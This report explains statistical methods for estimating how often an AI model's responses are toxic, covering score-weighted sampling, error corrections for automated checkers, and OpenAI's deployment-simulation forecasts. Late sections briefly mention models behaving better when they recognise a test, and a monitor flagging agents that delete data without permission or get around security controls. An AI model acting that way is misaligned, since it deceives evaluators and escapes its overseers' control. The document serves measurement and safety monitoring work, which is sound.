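The probability of picking a given response on any one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. A developer can make the draws without holding the whole log in memory. Using Pinterest's method, the developer would generate a random number U between 0 and 1 as each response arrives, compute −log(U)/weight, and keep the response if the result is among the smallest so far. Higher weights tend to produce smaller results, so responses with higher weights are more likely to stay in the sample.

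The sample now contains far too many toxic responses, and the estimate has to undo this. Each draw counts in inverse proportion to its probability:

estimated toxic rate = (sum of 1/probability over toxic draws) / (sum of 1/probability over all draws)

This is called a ratio estimator, because both the numerator and the denominator are estimated from the sample. Pinterest's version multiplies each term by the post's views. When the log already gives the exact number of responses, the developer can use that as the denominator and estimate only the toxic total. The ratio is useful for groups whose size is unknown, such as responses in Spanish, and one sample can be used to estimate rates for many such groups. The sample will contain few toxic responses from a small group, so the interval around that group's rate will be wide.

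### A worked example

Take a cruder checker than the one in the running example, with only two possible scores. It gives 0.985 to 2,000 of the day's responses, 160 of them toxic, and 0.005 to the other 198,000, 40 of them toxic. With γ at 1 and a floor of 0.005, the weights are 0.99 and 0.01. Each group's weights add up to 1,980, so on average 1,000 draws split evenly between them. A typical sample looks like this:

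| | High score | Low score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses in the log | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |
| Draws | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Responses each draw stands for | 4 | 396 | |
| Toxic draws | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Estimated toxic responses | 160 | 0 | 160 |

Before reweighting, 4% of the draws are toxic, forty times the true rate. Reweighting gives an estimate of 160 out of 200,000, or 0.08%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about one toxic response, too few to estimate the rate well.

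The estimate of 0.08% is slightly low because the sample missed the 40 toxic responses with low scores. About one in ten such samples would include one of them. That response would represent 396 responses, raising the estimate to 556 out of 200,000, or 0.28%. Across many samples, the estimates average the correct 0.1%, but most are a little too low and a few are much too high.

This makes the interval harder to calculate. One of Pinterest's methods is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the labelled draws, recomputes the estimate each time, and uses the spread of the results as the interval. If the sample contains no toxic response with a low score, none of the resamples will either, and the interval will be too narrow. The rule of three gives a more realistic upper limit. With no toxic responses among 500 low-scoring draws, up to 0.6% of the low-scoring responses could be toxic, many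 times the developer's estimate of 0.08% for the whole log. Pooling a month of such daily samples would lower that limit to 0.02%.

On the unlucky days, a single response accounts for 396 of the 556 estimated toxic responses. Pinterest's system flags estimates that depend this heavily on a few items, and experts then review those items' labels. This is sensible, but a correctly labeled response has to stay in the sample even if it makes the day's estimate look odd, because discarding such responses would remove the only evidence about what the checker misses.

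### How strongly to favour high scores

A sample with more toxic responses doesn't always give a more precise estimate. In the worked example, the estimate has a standard error of 0.064 percentage points, compared with 0.10 for a simple random sample of the same size. Raising the floor from 0.005 to 0.05 moves most of the draws to low-scoring responses. The sample then contains only about 13 toxic responses instead of 40, but the standard error falls to 0.053 because the low-scoring responses were the main source of uncertainty.

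Toxic responses that get low scores limit how much any checker can narrow the interval. Even if reviewers read every high-scoring response, they would still have to find the low-scoring toxic ones more or less at random. If a checker gives low scores to 20% of toxic responses, the interval can't be much narrower than 45% (the square root of 0.2) of its width under simple random sampling, unless reviewers read more responses.

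Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ by drawing samples of 10,000 from a simulated set of 300,000 posts, about 0.5% of which violated the policy. Compared with sampling by views alone, setting γ to 1 raised the share of violating posts in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the 95% interval about 46% narrower. Narrowing the interval that much by labeling more posts would take about 3.4 times as many labels. Setting γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. With γ at 4, a fifth of the sampled posts violated the policy, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with γ at 1, and wider than with sampling by views alone, because a few low-scoring posts with very large weights dominated every estimate.

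The simulation's scores separated violating from harmless posts fairly well, averaging 0.8 for violating posts and 0.2 for harmless ones. If a checker separated the assistant's responses equally well, 10,000 draws with γ at 1 would include about 40 toxic responses instead of 10, and the interval would shrink from 0.05%–0.18% to about 0.07%–0.13%.

Pinterest compared the two methods in production over a year of daily runs. Weighting by score multiplied the share of violating posts in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. The company doesn't disclose its actual violation rates or how much narrower the production intervals became. The simulation suggests that the gain in precision was much smaller than the gain in violating posts found.

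A low effective sample size is a common warning sign of excessive weighting. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the draws' weights in the estimate, divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of draws if all draws count equally. In the worked example it is about 510 out of 1,000, yet the sample gives a better estimate of the toxic rate than 1,000 random responses would. In Pinterest's simulation too, the effective sample size fell to 43% of the draws at γ = 1 while the interval became narrower. But a collapse, such as the drop to about 1% at γ = 4, is a danger sign.

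Dobi and colleagues recommend choosing γ for a new policy by trying 0 and 1 for a few days each and recording the effective sample size, the number of violating items and the width of the interval. The developer then picks the smallest value that finds enough violating items. They also suggest a very small floor. A developer whose checker often misses toxic responses should try larger floors too, because a floor ten times as high improved the estimate in the worked example.

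### When the score is poor or changes

A worse checker makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the scores in their simulation, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, in relative terms, while the interval became 27% wider with moderate degradation and 63% wider with severe degradation. The effective sample size barely changed, so it didn't reveal the degradation, but the number of violating posts in the sample fell by more than half. This is why Pinterest monitors both numbers.

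A developer can therefore replace the checker and still compare new estimates with old ones, which isn't possible with a raw flagged rate. When Pinterest updates its safety models, it samples with both the old and the new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within their margins of error. The developer must store each draw's probability along with its label, because the reweighting requires it. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes LASER, a tool that uses classifiers and reasoning models to find difficult conversations worth including in safety evaluations. Developers can use a collection assembled this way to estimate how common such cases are only if they know the probability of selecting each one.

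If the scores are poor enough, weighting by them can be worse than ignoring them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested several sampling methods for estimating how often a classifier is wrong. On a small breast cancer dataset with 50 labels, weighting by score had an efficiency of 0.92 relative to simple random sampling, meaning that its average squared error was slightly larger. They also tested a method that divides the data into groups, gives each group a share of the labels that matches its size, and weights by score only within groups. This raised the efficiency to 1.65, so random sampling would need about 65% more labels to match it. On a dataset of handwritten digits, however, grouping lowered the efficiency from 3.44 to 2.20.

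For an assistant, language is a promising way to form the groups. If a checker gives low scores to abusive Hindi, a score-weighted sample would include fewer Hindi responses, whereas grouping by language guarantees that reviewers read them in proportion to their share of the log. Grouping by score would defeat the purpose, because high-scoring responses make up 1% of the log in the worked example and would get only 1% of the labels.

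### What the log leaves out

These intervals describe only the traffic the developer can sample, which is often not all of it. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of sharing their messages for model training, users who said they were under 18, and logged-out users. They also excluded deleted conversations, deactivated or banned accounts, and all business and education plans.

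These gaps matter more for toxicity than for most questions about usage. Banned accounts probably include many people who tried to provoke abuse, and users may well delete conversations that upset them. Leaving out these accounts and conversations would tend to make the toxic rate look too low. Excluding business customers could make it look too high if their employees mostly ask for summaries and spreadsheets.

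There is little public evidence on how deleted conversations differ from the rest. In a legal dispute, OpenAI offered to sample recent chats to see whether those marked for deletion contained disproportionate evidence of users getting around news paywalls (Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI proposes sampling 10 million chats*). It hoped to end a US order that required it to preserve users' data. A developer with lawful access to conversations awaiting deletion could make the same comparison for toxicity.

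OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers only the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It excludes enterprise use and the coding tool Codex, and notes that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. Data from applications built on OpenAI's models usually isn't shared with OpenAI for model improvement either, since business and API customers are opted out by default, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The developer of a shopping assistant therefore can't use a toxic rate measured on ChatGPT as an estimate for the assistant, and has to sample the assistant's own log.

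Even that log may be incomplete, because many applications store only a fraction of their responses, and the fraction can change when engineers adjust the logging. If an application stores 10% of responses on weekdays and 5% at weekends, each stored weekend response should count twice as much as a weekday one. OpenAI makes a similar correction to its monthly sample of 100,000 messages, weighting each day to match its true share of the month's traffic. The weights never exceed 1.5, so the correction is small.

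Reweighting can't correct for traffic that has no chance of being sampled. Suppose the assistant's developer can sample only 90% of responses and measures a toxic rate of 0.1%. If 1% of the other 10% are toxic, the overall rate is 0.19%, nearly double the measured one. A larger sample from the same 90% would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. The developer can usually count the excluded responses without reading them, and should publish that count with the rate. Meta similarly notes that its measurements cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and leave out private conversations.

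## How wrong is the raw percentage, and how is it corrected?

Measuring a rare toxic rate by hand requires people to read many responses. A checker can process the whole log at low cost, but the percentage it flags can be far from the true toxic rate. In the running example, the checker flags 0.59% of responses, while only 0.1% are toxic. A formula from the 1970s corrects this error exactly if the developer knows the checker's error rates. When toxic responses are rare, however, estimating those error rates can take more human labels than measuring the toxic rate directly.

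### How the errors add up

The checker flags some toxic responses and some harmless ones, so:

flagged rate = sensitivity × toxic rate + false positive rate × (1 − toxic rate)

For the assistant, this is 90% of 0.1% plus 0.5% of 99.9%, or 0.09% + 0.50% = 0.59%.

Missed responses can lower the flagged rate by at most the true toxic rate, but false alarms can raise it by more than that. Dobi and colleagues show that when violations are rare, the relative error is roughly the false positive rate divided by the true rate, minus a small correction for misses. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would make the assistant look 90% more toxic than it is.

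This checker's false positives and false negatives cancel out only when 4.8% of responses are toxic. The flagged rate is too high when the true toxic rate is below 4.8%, and too low when it is above.

False alarms also hide progress. If the developer halved the toxic rate to 0.05%, the flagged rate would fall only from 0.59% to 0.54%.

Checking more responses doesn't correct the error in the raw percentage. With 200,000 responses, the usual 95% interval around the flagged rate is 0.56% to 0.62%, which is narrow but far from the true rate. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) built intervals of this kind from an LLM judge's uncorrected quality scores. In 50 runs, none of the intervals contained the true value.

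### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the formula for the toxic rate gives:

toxic rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the assistant, the unrounded flagged rate is 0.5895%. Subtracting 0.5% leaves 0.0895%, and dividing by 0.895 gives 0.1%, the true rate.

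The correction subtracts the false positive rate from the raw percentage, and the two are nearly equal, so a small error in the false positive rate causes a large error in the result. If the developer believed the false positive rate was 0.4% when it was actually 0.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, more than double the true rate. An error in sensitivity matters much less: believing it was 80% when it was actually 90% would only change the result to 0.11%.

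The developer has to estimate both error rates from a validation set, a set of responses that people have labelled and the checker has also judged. If it contains 2,000 harmless responses, the checker will wrongly flag about 10 of them, but it could easily flag 7 or 13 by chance. The corrected rate would be 0.27% with 7 false alarms and −0.07% with 13. It is negative whenever there are 12 or more, which happens about 30% of the time.

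The corrected figure is therefore 0.10% plus or minus about 0.35 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 points takes about 95,000 harmless responses. The number of false alarms in the traffic also varies by chance. This adds a margin of about 0.04 points to a single day's figure, even if the developer knows the error rates exactly, but pooling several weeks makes it negligible.

The correction can be imprecise even for common behaviour. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) used it to estimate how often language models agree with authoritarian statements in open-ended answers. The corrected rate for EuroLLM 9B was 52.1%, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

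### Intervals and the choice of labels

A corrected rate needs an interval that covers the uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the traffic. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give one based on earlier work in veterinary medicine. In this report's terms, the margin is:

1.96 × √(A + B + C) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

where

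- A = flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) / number of production responses
- B = (1 − toxic rate)² × false positive rate × (1 − false positive rate) / number of harmless validation responses
- C = toxic rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of toxic validation responses

Before using the formula, the developer adds one flagged and one unflagged response to each half of the validation set, and about two of each to the production counts. This keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when counts are small. The method also shifts the interval's centre slightly and cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%.

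Suppose the checker flags 10 of the 2,000 harmless responses in the validation set and 90 of the 100 toxic ones. The extra false alarm raises the estimated false positive rate to 0.55%, which lowers the centre of the interval to 0.04%. The interval runs from 0% to 0.41%. Almost 99% of the variance comes from B, the uncertainty about harmless responses.

This suggests spending most of the labels on harmless responses. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed budget:

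harmless labels per toxic label ≈ (1 / flagged rate − 1) × √(false positive rate / miss rate)

The miss rate, the share of toxic responses that the checker fails to flag, is 10% here. The rule for splitting the labels gives 38 harmless ones for every toxic one. It uses the flagged rate in place of the true toxic rate, which is reasonable when the checker is accurate and toxic responses are common, but here the flagged rate is six times the true rate. Using the true rate would give about 223 to one, but with 2,000 labels this changes the width of the interval by only about 1%. An equal split would make the interval about 40% wider.

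A developer can't measure sensitivity on toxic responses that the checker found, because it flagged all of them. The few toxic examples needed can come from user complaints or a second checker, but these also tend to find the more obvious cases.

Lee and colleagues also compare the correction with ignoring the checker and measuring the rate directly from labels. Which is better depends on the checker's two error rates and the true rate, and the checker is most likely to help when the true rate is near 50%. For the assistant, direct measurement is much better. A random sample of about 15,000 labelled responses would give a margin of 0.05 points, while the correction needs 95,000 for the same margin. With 90% sensitivity, the correction would be better only if the false positive rate were below about 0.07%, or one in 1,400 harmless responses.

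The corrected percentage can be a worse estimate than one from human labels alone, even when what is being measured isn't rare. Lee and colleagues tested seven LLM judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

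### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen method wastes information. Reviewers have to label a random sample of ordinary traffic to find 2,000 harmless responses. The toxic responses in that sample are direct evidence of the toxic rate, but the method uses them only to estimate the checker's sensitivity.

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that evidence. The developer labels a random sample of production responses, measures how far the checker's flagged rate is from the reviewers' toxic rate in that sample, and subtracts the gap from the flagged rate for all traffic:

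toxic rate = production flagged rate − (sample flagged rate − sample toxic rate)

In a typical random sample of 10,000 responses, reviewers call 10 toxic and the checker flags 59. The gap is 0.49 percentage points, and subtracting it from the raw 0.59% gives 0.10%. The developer can make this correction without estimating the checker's sensitivity or false positive rate.

This version trusts the checker too much. If the sample happens to contain five fewer false alarms than usual, the estimate rises as though five toxic responses had been found. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the checker's influence:

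toxic rate = sample toxic rate + λ × (production flagged rate − sample flagged rate)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves the checker out. The best value for the assistant is about 0.15, roughly the checker's precision. About 15% of flags are correct, so each extra flag adds about 0.15 to the expected number of toxic responses.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that with large random samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen whenever the checker is imperfect. They also proved that no well-behaved method can beat PPI++ with the best λ when verdicts are yes or no. For 10,000 random labels from the assistant's traffic, their formulas give these approximate margins:

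| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.062 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±0.160 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±0.144 |
| PPI++ | ±0.058 |

PPI++ is the only method that does better than ignoring the checker, and it narrows the interval by just 7%, about as much as 1,500 extra labels would. The gain is small because most flags are false alarms, so the number of flags is a poor indicator of the number of toxic responses.

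Prediction-powered inference is more useful for common behaviour than for rare behaviour. Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, used 1,000 human-labelled tweets to correct a language model's labels for more than 17 million. About a third of the tweets portrayed someone as an enemy or attacked them with contempt, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain roughly 300 examples, while the same number of the assistant's responses would contain one toxic response.

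Adding an LLM judge's predictions to human labels may not help even when the outcome being measured is common. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares LLM judges with workers' own ratings of AI output. Adding the judge's predictions to a small set of human labels typically left the spread of the estimates unchanged, and the intervals around the estimates were wider for every number of human labels tested.

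### Small validation sets

Chen and colleagues' proofs assume large samples, and their simulations used true rates of 10% to 90%. Neither condition holds for a small team measuring rare toxicity. If the sample contains ten toxic responses, the developer has to estimate λ from those ten, and a symmetric margin is only a rough guide. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes more generally that a correction shares any small-sample faults of the interval method it uses.

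Using a model to choose which responses to label doesn't remove the problem. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) reports that one such method had "severe undercoverage" on a dataset of rare events, meaning its intervals missed the true value far more often than they should have.

Weak checkers make small validation sets even less reliable. Youden's J, the usual measure of a checker's strength, is its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags toxic and harmless responses equally often. Since Rogan-Gladen divides by J, a low value magnifies every error. When Chen and colleagues tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes with 40 to 50 labels each, Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide on average, compared with 27 to 30 for PPI++.

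In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting J with every corrected estimate and making a weaker claim when J is low. PPI++ handles a poor checker better because λ falls towards zero, leaving an estimate based on the human labels.

When toxicity is rare, the corrected rate can be imprecise even if the checker has a high J. The checker in the running example has a J of 0.895, far higher than that of any judge in Fiedler's tests, but its corrected rate is still uncertain by 0.35 points with 2,000 harmless labels. A developer should also compare the false positive rate with the flagged rate, because the correction will be imprecise if they are close.

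### When validation and production data differ

Developers would like to label one validation set and reuse it for months, but researchers disagree about which correction allows this. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen because a checker's sensitivity and false positive rate can stay the same when the toxic rate changes, while its precision and the gap that prediction-powered inference subtracts cannot. Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ because its estimates are more precise, but their proofs assume that the labelled and unlabelled responses come from the same population, and they leave other cases to future work.

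Two changes to the assistant show what is at stake. In the first, the developer labelled a random sample during a bad launch week, when 1% of responses were toxic, and the rate has since fallen to 0.1%. In the second, the toxic rate was 0.1% all along, but the assistant has begun to discuss crime novels and the checker's false positive rate has risen from 0.5% to 0.6%. The true toxic rate is now 0.1% in both cases. Ignoring chance variation, and assuming that the sample is small compared with the traffic, the old labels give these estimates:

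| Method | Toxic rate has fallen | False positive rate has risen |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.10% | 0.21% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 0.19% | 0.20% |
| PPI++ | 0.48% | 0.12% |

After the first change, Rogan-Gladen gives the true rate, whereas PPI++ gives almost five times that rate. About 65% of flags were correct during the launch week, so PPI++'s λ was about 0.64, far too high for the later traffic. After the second change, PPI++ is nearly right because its λ of 0.15 discounts most of the extra flags. Rogan-Gladen counts them as new toxic responses, which doubles its estimate.

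The experiments on each side fit this pattern. Landesberg and Narayan, whose method translates judge scores into expected human labels, tested Lee and colleagues' claim on 9,999 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They varied the share of positive labels in the validation set from 30% to 70% while the test set stayed at about 51%. Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 percentage points. Landesberg and Narayan's method was off by 14 points when the validation share was 30% or 70%, but it was more than three times as accurate as Rogan-Gladen when the two sets had matching shares.

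Fiedler tested the assumption that a judge's error rates stay the same from one model to another. Two judges graded answers to biology questions by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but Rogan-Gladen with one set of error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. The judges were weak and graded correctness rather than toxicity, so the test doesn't show how much a toxicity checker's error rates vary, but it does show that a developer can't assume they stay the same when the model changes.

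A new model or prompt can change both the toxic rate and the style that triggers false alarms, so old labels aren't safe to reuse with either method. Landesberg and Narayan suggest auditing the correction in each new setting with 50 to 200 fresh labels. In their test, this audit caught a deliberately unhelpful model whose quality the judge had overrated by 31 points on a 100-point scale. For the assistant, 200 random responses would contain about one flagged response and probably no toxic ones, so almost any correction would pass an audit of this size.

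Fresh labels also have to come from a representative sample of the traffic. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tests whether prediction-powered inference can correct a human sample with the wrong mix of people. On average, the corrected estimates were further from the full human result than estimates from the unrepresentative sample alone. If reviewers label only English responses, a correction probably won't make up for the lack of labels in other languages.

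### Labelling flagged and unflagged responses separately

A developer can avoid estimating the checker's error rates by having people label one random sample of flagged responses and another of unflagged ones, both from the traffic being measured:

toxic rate = flagged rate × toxic share of flagged sample + (1 − flagged rate) × toxic share of unflagged sample

The first term counts the toxic responses the checker caught, and the second counts those it missed. Chen and colleagues' most precise estimator works the same way but uses a single random sample. At the rate the checker flags the assistant's responses, a random sample of 3,500 would include only about 20 flagged ones. Sampling flagged and unflagged responses separately lets the developer choose how many of each to read.

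Suppose reviewers label 500 of the day's 1,179 flagged responses and call 76 toxic. That is 15.2%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Since 0.59% of all responses were flagged, the toxic responses that the checker caught make up 0.09% of all responses, plus or minus 0.02 points. The overall toxic rate is therefore at least about 0.07%.

The misses are harder to measure. The checker missed 20 toxic responses among 198,821 unflagged ones, or about one in 10,000. If reviewers label 3,000 unflagged responses, there is about a 74% chance that they will find no toxic ones. If they find none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 0.1% of unflagged responses, or about 200 misses, when the actual number is 20.

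Adding the caught and missed toxic responses together gives a toxic rate between about 0.07% and 0.21%. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the misses. Labelling every flagged response would give the exact rate of caught toxic responses, but the upper end of the total would still be about 0.19%. Lowering the upper limit on misses to 0.02% would require labelling 15,000 unflagged responses and finding none toxic, but a sample that large would usually contain at least one toxic response.

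The two-group method is still a better use of 3,500 labels than a simple random sample, which would typically contain three or four toxic responses. Finding three would give an interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.25%. The developer can improve the two-group method by sampling more heavily from unflagged responses that score just below the threshold, then reweighting the results as in the previous section. This helps only if the toxic responses the checker misses tend to have scores in that range.

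The labels must come from the same period as the flagged rate. With a precision measured during the bad launch week, the method would estimate 0.48% instead of 0.1%, the same error as with PPI++ in the first case above.

### When a correction is worth making

Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate from its language-model labeller and monitors the labeller's error rates. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between the model's and people's measurements approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect.

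In the running example, the false positive rate is 85% of the flagged rate, so the rule clearly calls for a correction. The correction would be unnecessary only if the checker wrongly flagged about one in 10,000 harmless responses or fewer. At one in 10,000, the flagged rate would be almost exactly 0.1%, because the false alarms would offset the 10% of toxic responses that the checker missed. Confirming a false positive rate that low would take a sample of 30,000 harmless responses with none flagged.

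Rogan-Gladen is least precise in the cases where, by this rule, the raw rate is too biased to publish. In those cases, a developer should usually label flagged and unflagged responses instead. If Rogan-Gladen is the only option, the developer can follow Dobi and colleagues, who size their validation sets by the number of harmless examples, for the same reason that B has the largest effect on the width of the interval above.

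They also warn that error rates may be related to risk or exposure. If the content that models consider risky is also harder to label, a validation set chosen for convenience gives the wrong error rates even if every label in it is correct. Suppose 5% of the assistant's harmless responses are about sensitive subjects such as crime or slurs, and the checker flags 8.1% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. The checker's overall false positive rate is then 0.5%. If half the harmless responses in the validation set are about sensitive subjects, the measured false positive rate is 4.1% and the corrected toxic rate becomes −4%. If none are, the measured false positive rate is 0.1% and the corrected toxic rate is 0.54%, hardly better than no correction.

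Pinterest avoids this by drawing its validation items with the same sampling probabilities as the main sample and reweighting them the same way. For the assistant, the validation items could be a random sample of production responses, but not a public benchmark.

False positives push the rate upwards, so when it rises suddenly, Pinterest runs the labeller again on the same items, in addition to the expert review described earlier, before accepting that the rise is real. The experts usually find that false positives are borderline cases rather than plainly harmless posts. More false positives may therefore still mean that users are having a worse experience, but they don't mean that more posts violate the written policy.

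Human reviewers have a false positive rate too. On Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets for two policies, taking the majority vote of three reviewers lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points compared with a single reviewer. Ordinary assistant traffic is probably easier to judge, but even a human false positive rate of 0.1% would double the assistant's measured toxic rate. In the sample of 3,000 unflagged responses, reviewers would wrongly count about three harmless responses as toxic ones that the checker missed. At least two more people should therefore read every response that the first reviewer calls toxic, which adds little work because there are only a few.

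### What to report with the percentage

Anyone publishing a percentage should say whether it is a raw flagged rate or an estimate of the toxic rate. An estimate is worth publishing alongside the flagged rate, so readers can see how much the correction changed. For a corrected figure, Fiedler recommends naming the method, describing the validation labels and giving the checker's sensitivity and false positive rate with intervals. The report should also say which sources of uncertainty are included in the interval around the published percentage, because an interval that reflects only the number of responses checked is misleading when most of the uncertainty comes from the checker's error rates.

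Readers also need to know the denominator, the dates, the policy, the versions of the assistant and checker, the threshold and any traffic left out of the sample. If the developer labelled both flagged and unflagged responses, separate figures for the harmful responses the checker caught and those it missed are more informative than one combined number.

For the running example, the report could read: "The assistant gave 200,000 responses on 1 December, and the checker flagged 0.59% of them. Reviewers labelled random samples of 500 flagged and 3,000 unflagged responses from that day. From their labels, we estimate that 0.09% of all responses were toxic and flagged, with a 95% interval of 0.07% to 0.11%. The reviewers found no toxic responses in the unflagged sample, but up to another 0.1% of all responses could have been toxic and missed by the checker."

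## What rates have developers published, and can they be forecast?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model in April 2026, includes two harassment rates that differ by a factor of more than 300. On a set of difficult prompts, 17.8% of responses broke the harassment policy. On ordinary ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of responses would be marked as potentially breaking it.

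### Hard prompts and ordinary prompts

The card reports the first figure as 0.822, the share of responses that did not break the policy. OpenAI built this test around real conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, because newer models had nearly perfect scores on its older tests. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

To get the second figure, OpenAI took recent conversations with GPT-5.4, the previous model, had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each, and labelled the new responses automatically. Most ordinary conversations contain nothing that would prompt a model to be abusive. The two figures would agree exactly if about one message in 320 were as difficult as the test prompts and the model never failed on the rest.

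Hard prompts are an efficient way to find failures. At these rates, 100 hard prompts produce about 18 bad responses, while finding 18 in ordinary traffic takes about 32,000 messages. Hard prompts suit developers who want examples to study or a quick check that a new model handles abuse no worse than the old one. But the failure rate on hard prompts doesn't measure how often users encounter harassment, and neither do the defect rates that Magooda and colleagues measured with simulated users.

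The 0.056% rate is for the model alone. ChatGPT has further safeguards that stop some harmful responses, so OpenAI expects the rate in production to be lower. Developers who publish similar figures should say whether they measured what the model writes or what users see.

It is also a flagged rate, not corrected for the grader's mistakes. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,800 would produce a rate of 0.056% even if the model never harassed anyone. Grader mistakes did distort one of the hard-prompt results. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations.

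### What the later cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) puts the expected harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, at 8.6 per 100,000 turns, or 0.0086%. This is about a sixth of GPT-5.5's 0.056%, but most of the difference is probably due to a change in measurement. When OpenAI ran both models through the same new procedure, it found significant changes only in sexual content and mental health. The comparison was sensitive enough to detect a rise in sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07%, so it would almost certainly have detected a sixfold fall in harassment.

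The new procedure also prevented OpenAI from checking its April forecast of 0.056%. Production rates measured the new way were not comparable with estimates made the old way, so nobody outside the company knows whether the forecast was close.

The hard-prompt scores have a similar problem. The July card merges hate and harassment into one test, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.982 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.000. The scores it lists for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models are identical to their hate-only scores in the April card, so it appears to mix results from two versions of the test. The increase from GPT-5.4's 0.943 to GPT-5.5's 1.000 may therefore not reflect a real improvement.

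In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) renamed the hard-prompt measure "safe completion rate" and extended it to cover the model's actions as well as its text. Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol. The card's section on model safety gives a forecast for coding work by OpenAI's own staff, but none for ordinary ChatGPT traffic. In the coding forecast, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of 54,218 replayed tasks for Astra and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That misbehaviour includes deleting data without permission and getting around security controls, but not toxicity.

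### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls its forecasting method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
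2. Have the new model write the next response, under conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Search the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet, and add any important ones to the list.
4. Fix the grader's instructions for each category and have it label every response. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real responses and compare.

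Because the conversations are real, the developer doesn't have to guess which requests will cause trouble or how common they are. The model is also less likely to behave unusually well because it recognises a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the items in each group of conventional tests.

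The method regenerates only one response per conversation and keeps the old model's earlier responses, so the simulation could miss a new model becoming ruder over several turns. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

Their study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories, of which eleven are kinds of disallowed content, including harassment and hate, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing web search results. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses.

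The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes. They registered the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After making the simulation more realistic, they registered a revised set on April 20. The model was already in use by then, but none of them looked at the production results until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

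### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a new version may only need to know whether the rate will rise or fall. Across the three launches, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the hard prompts in 16.

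Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were for extremism. Every model scored perfectly on the extremism prompts, so the test couldn't distinguish between them and predicted no change, while the production rate rose, fell and rose again.

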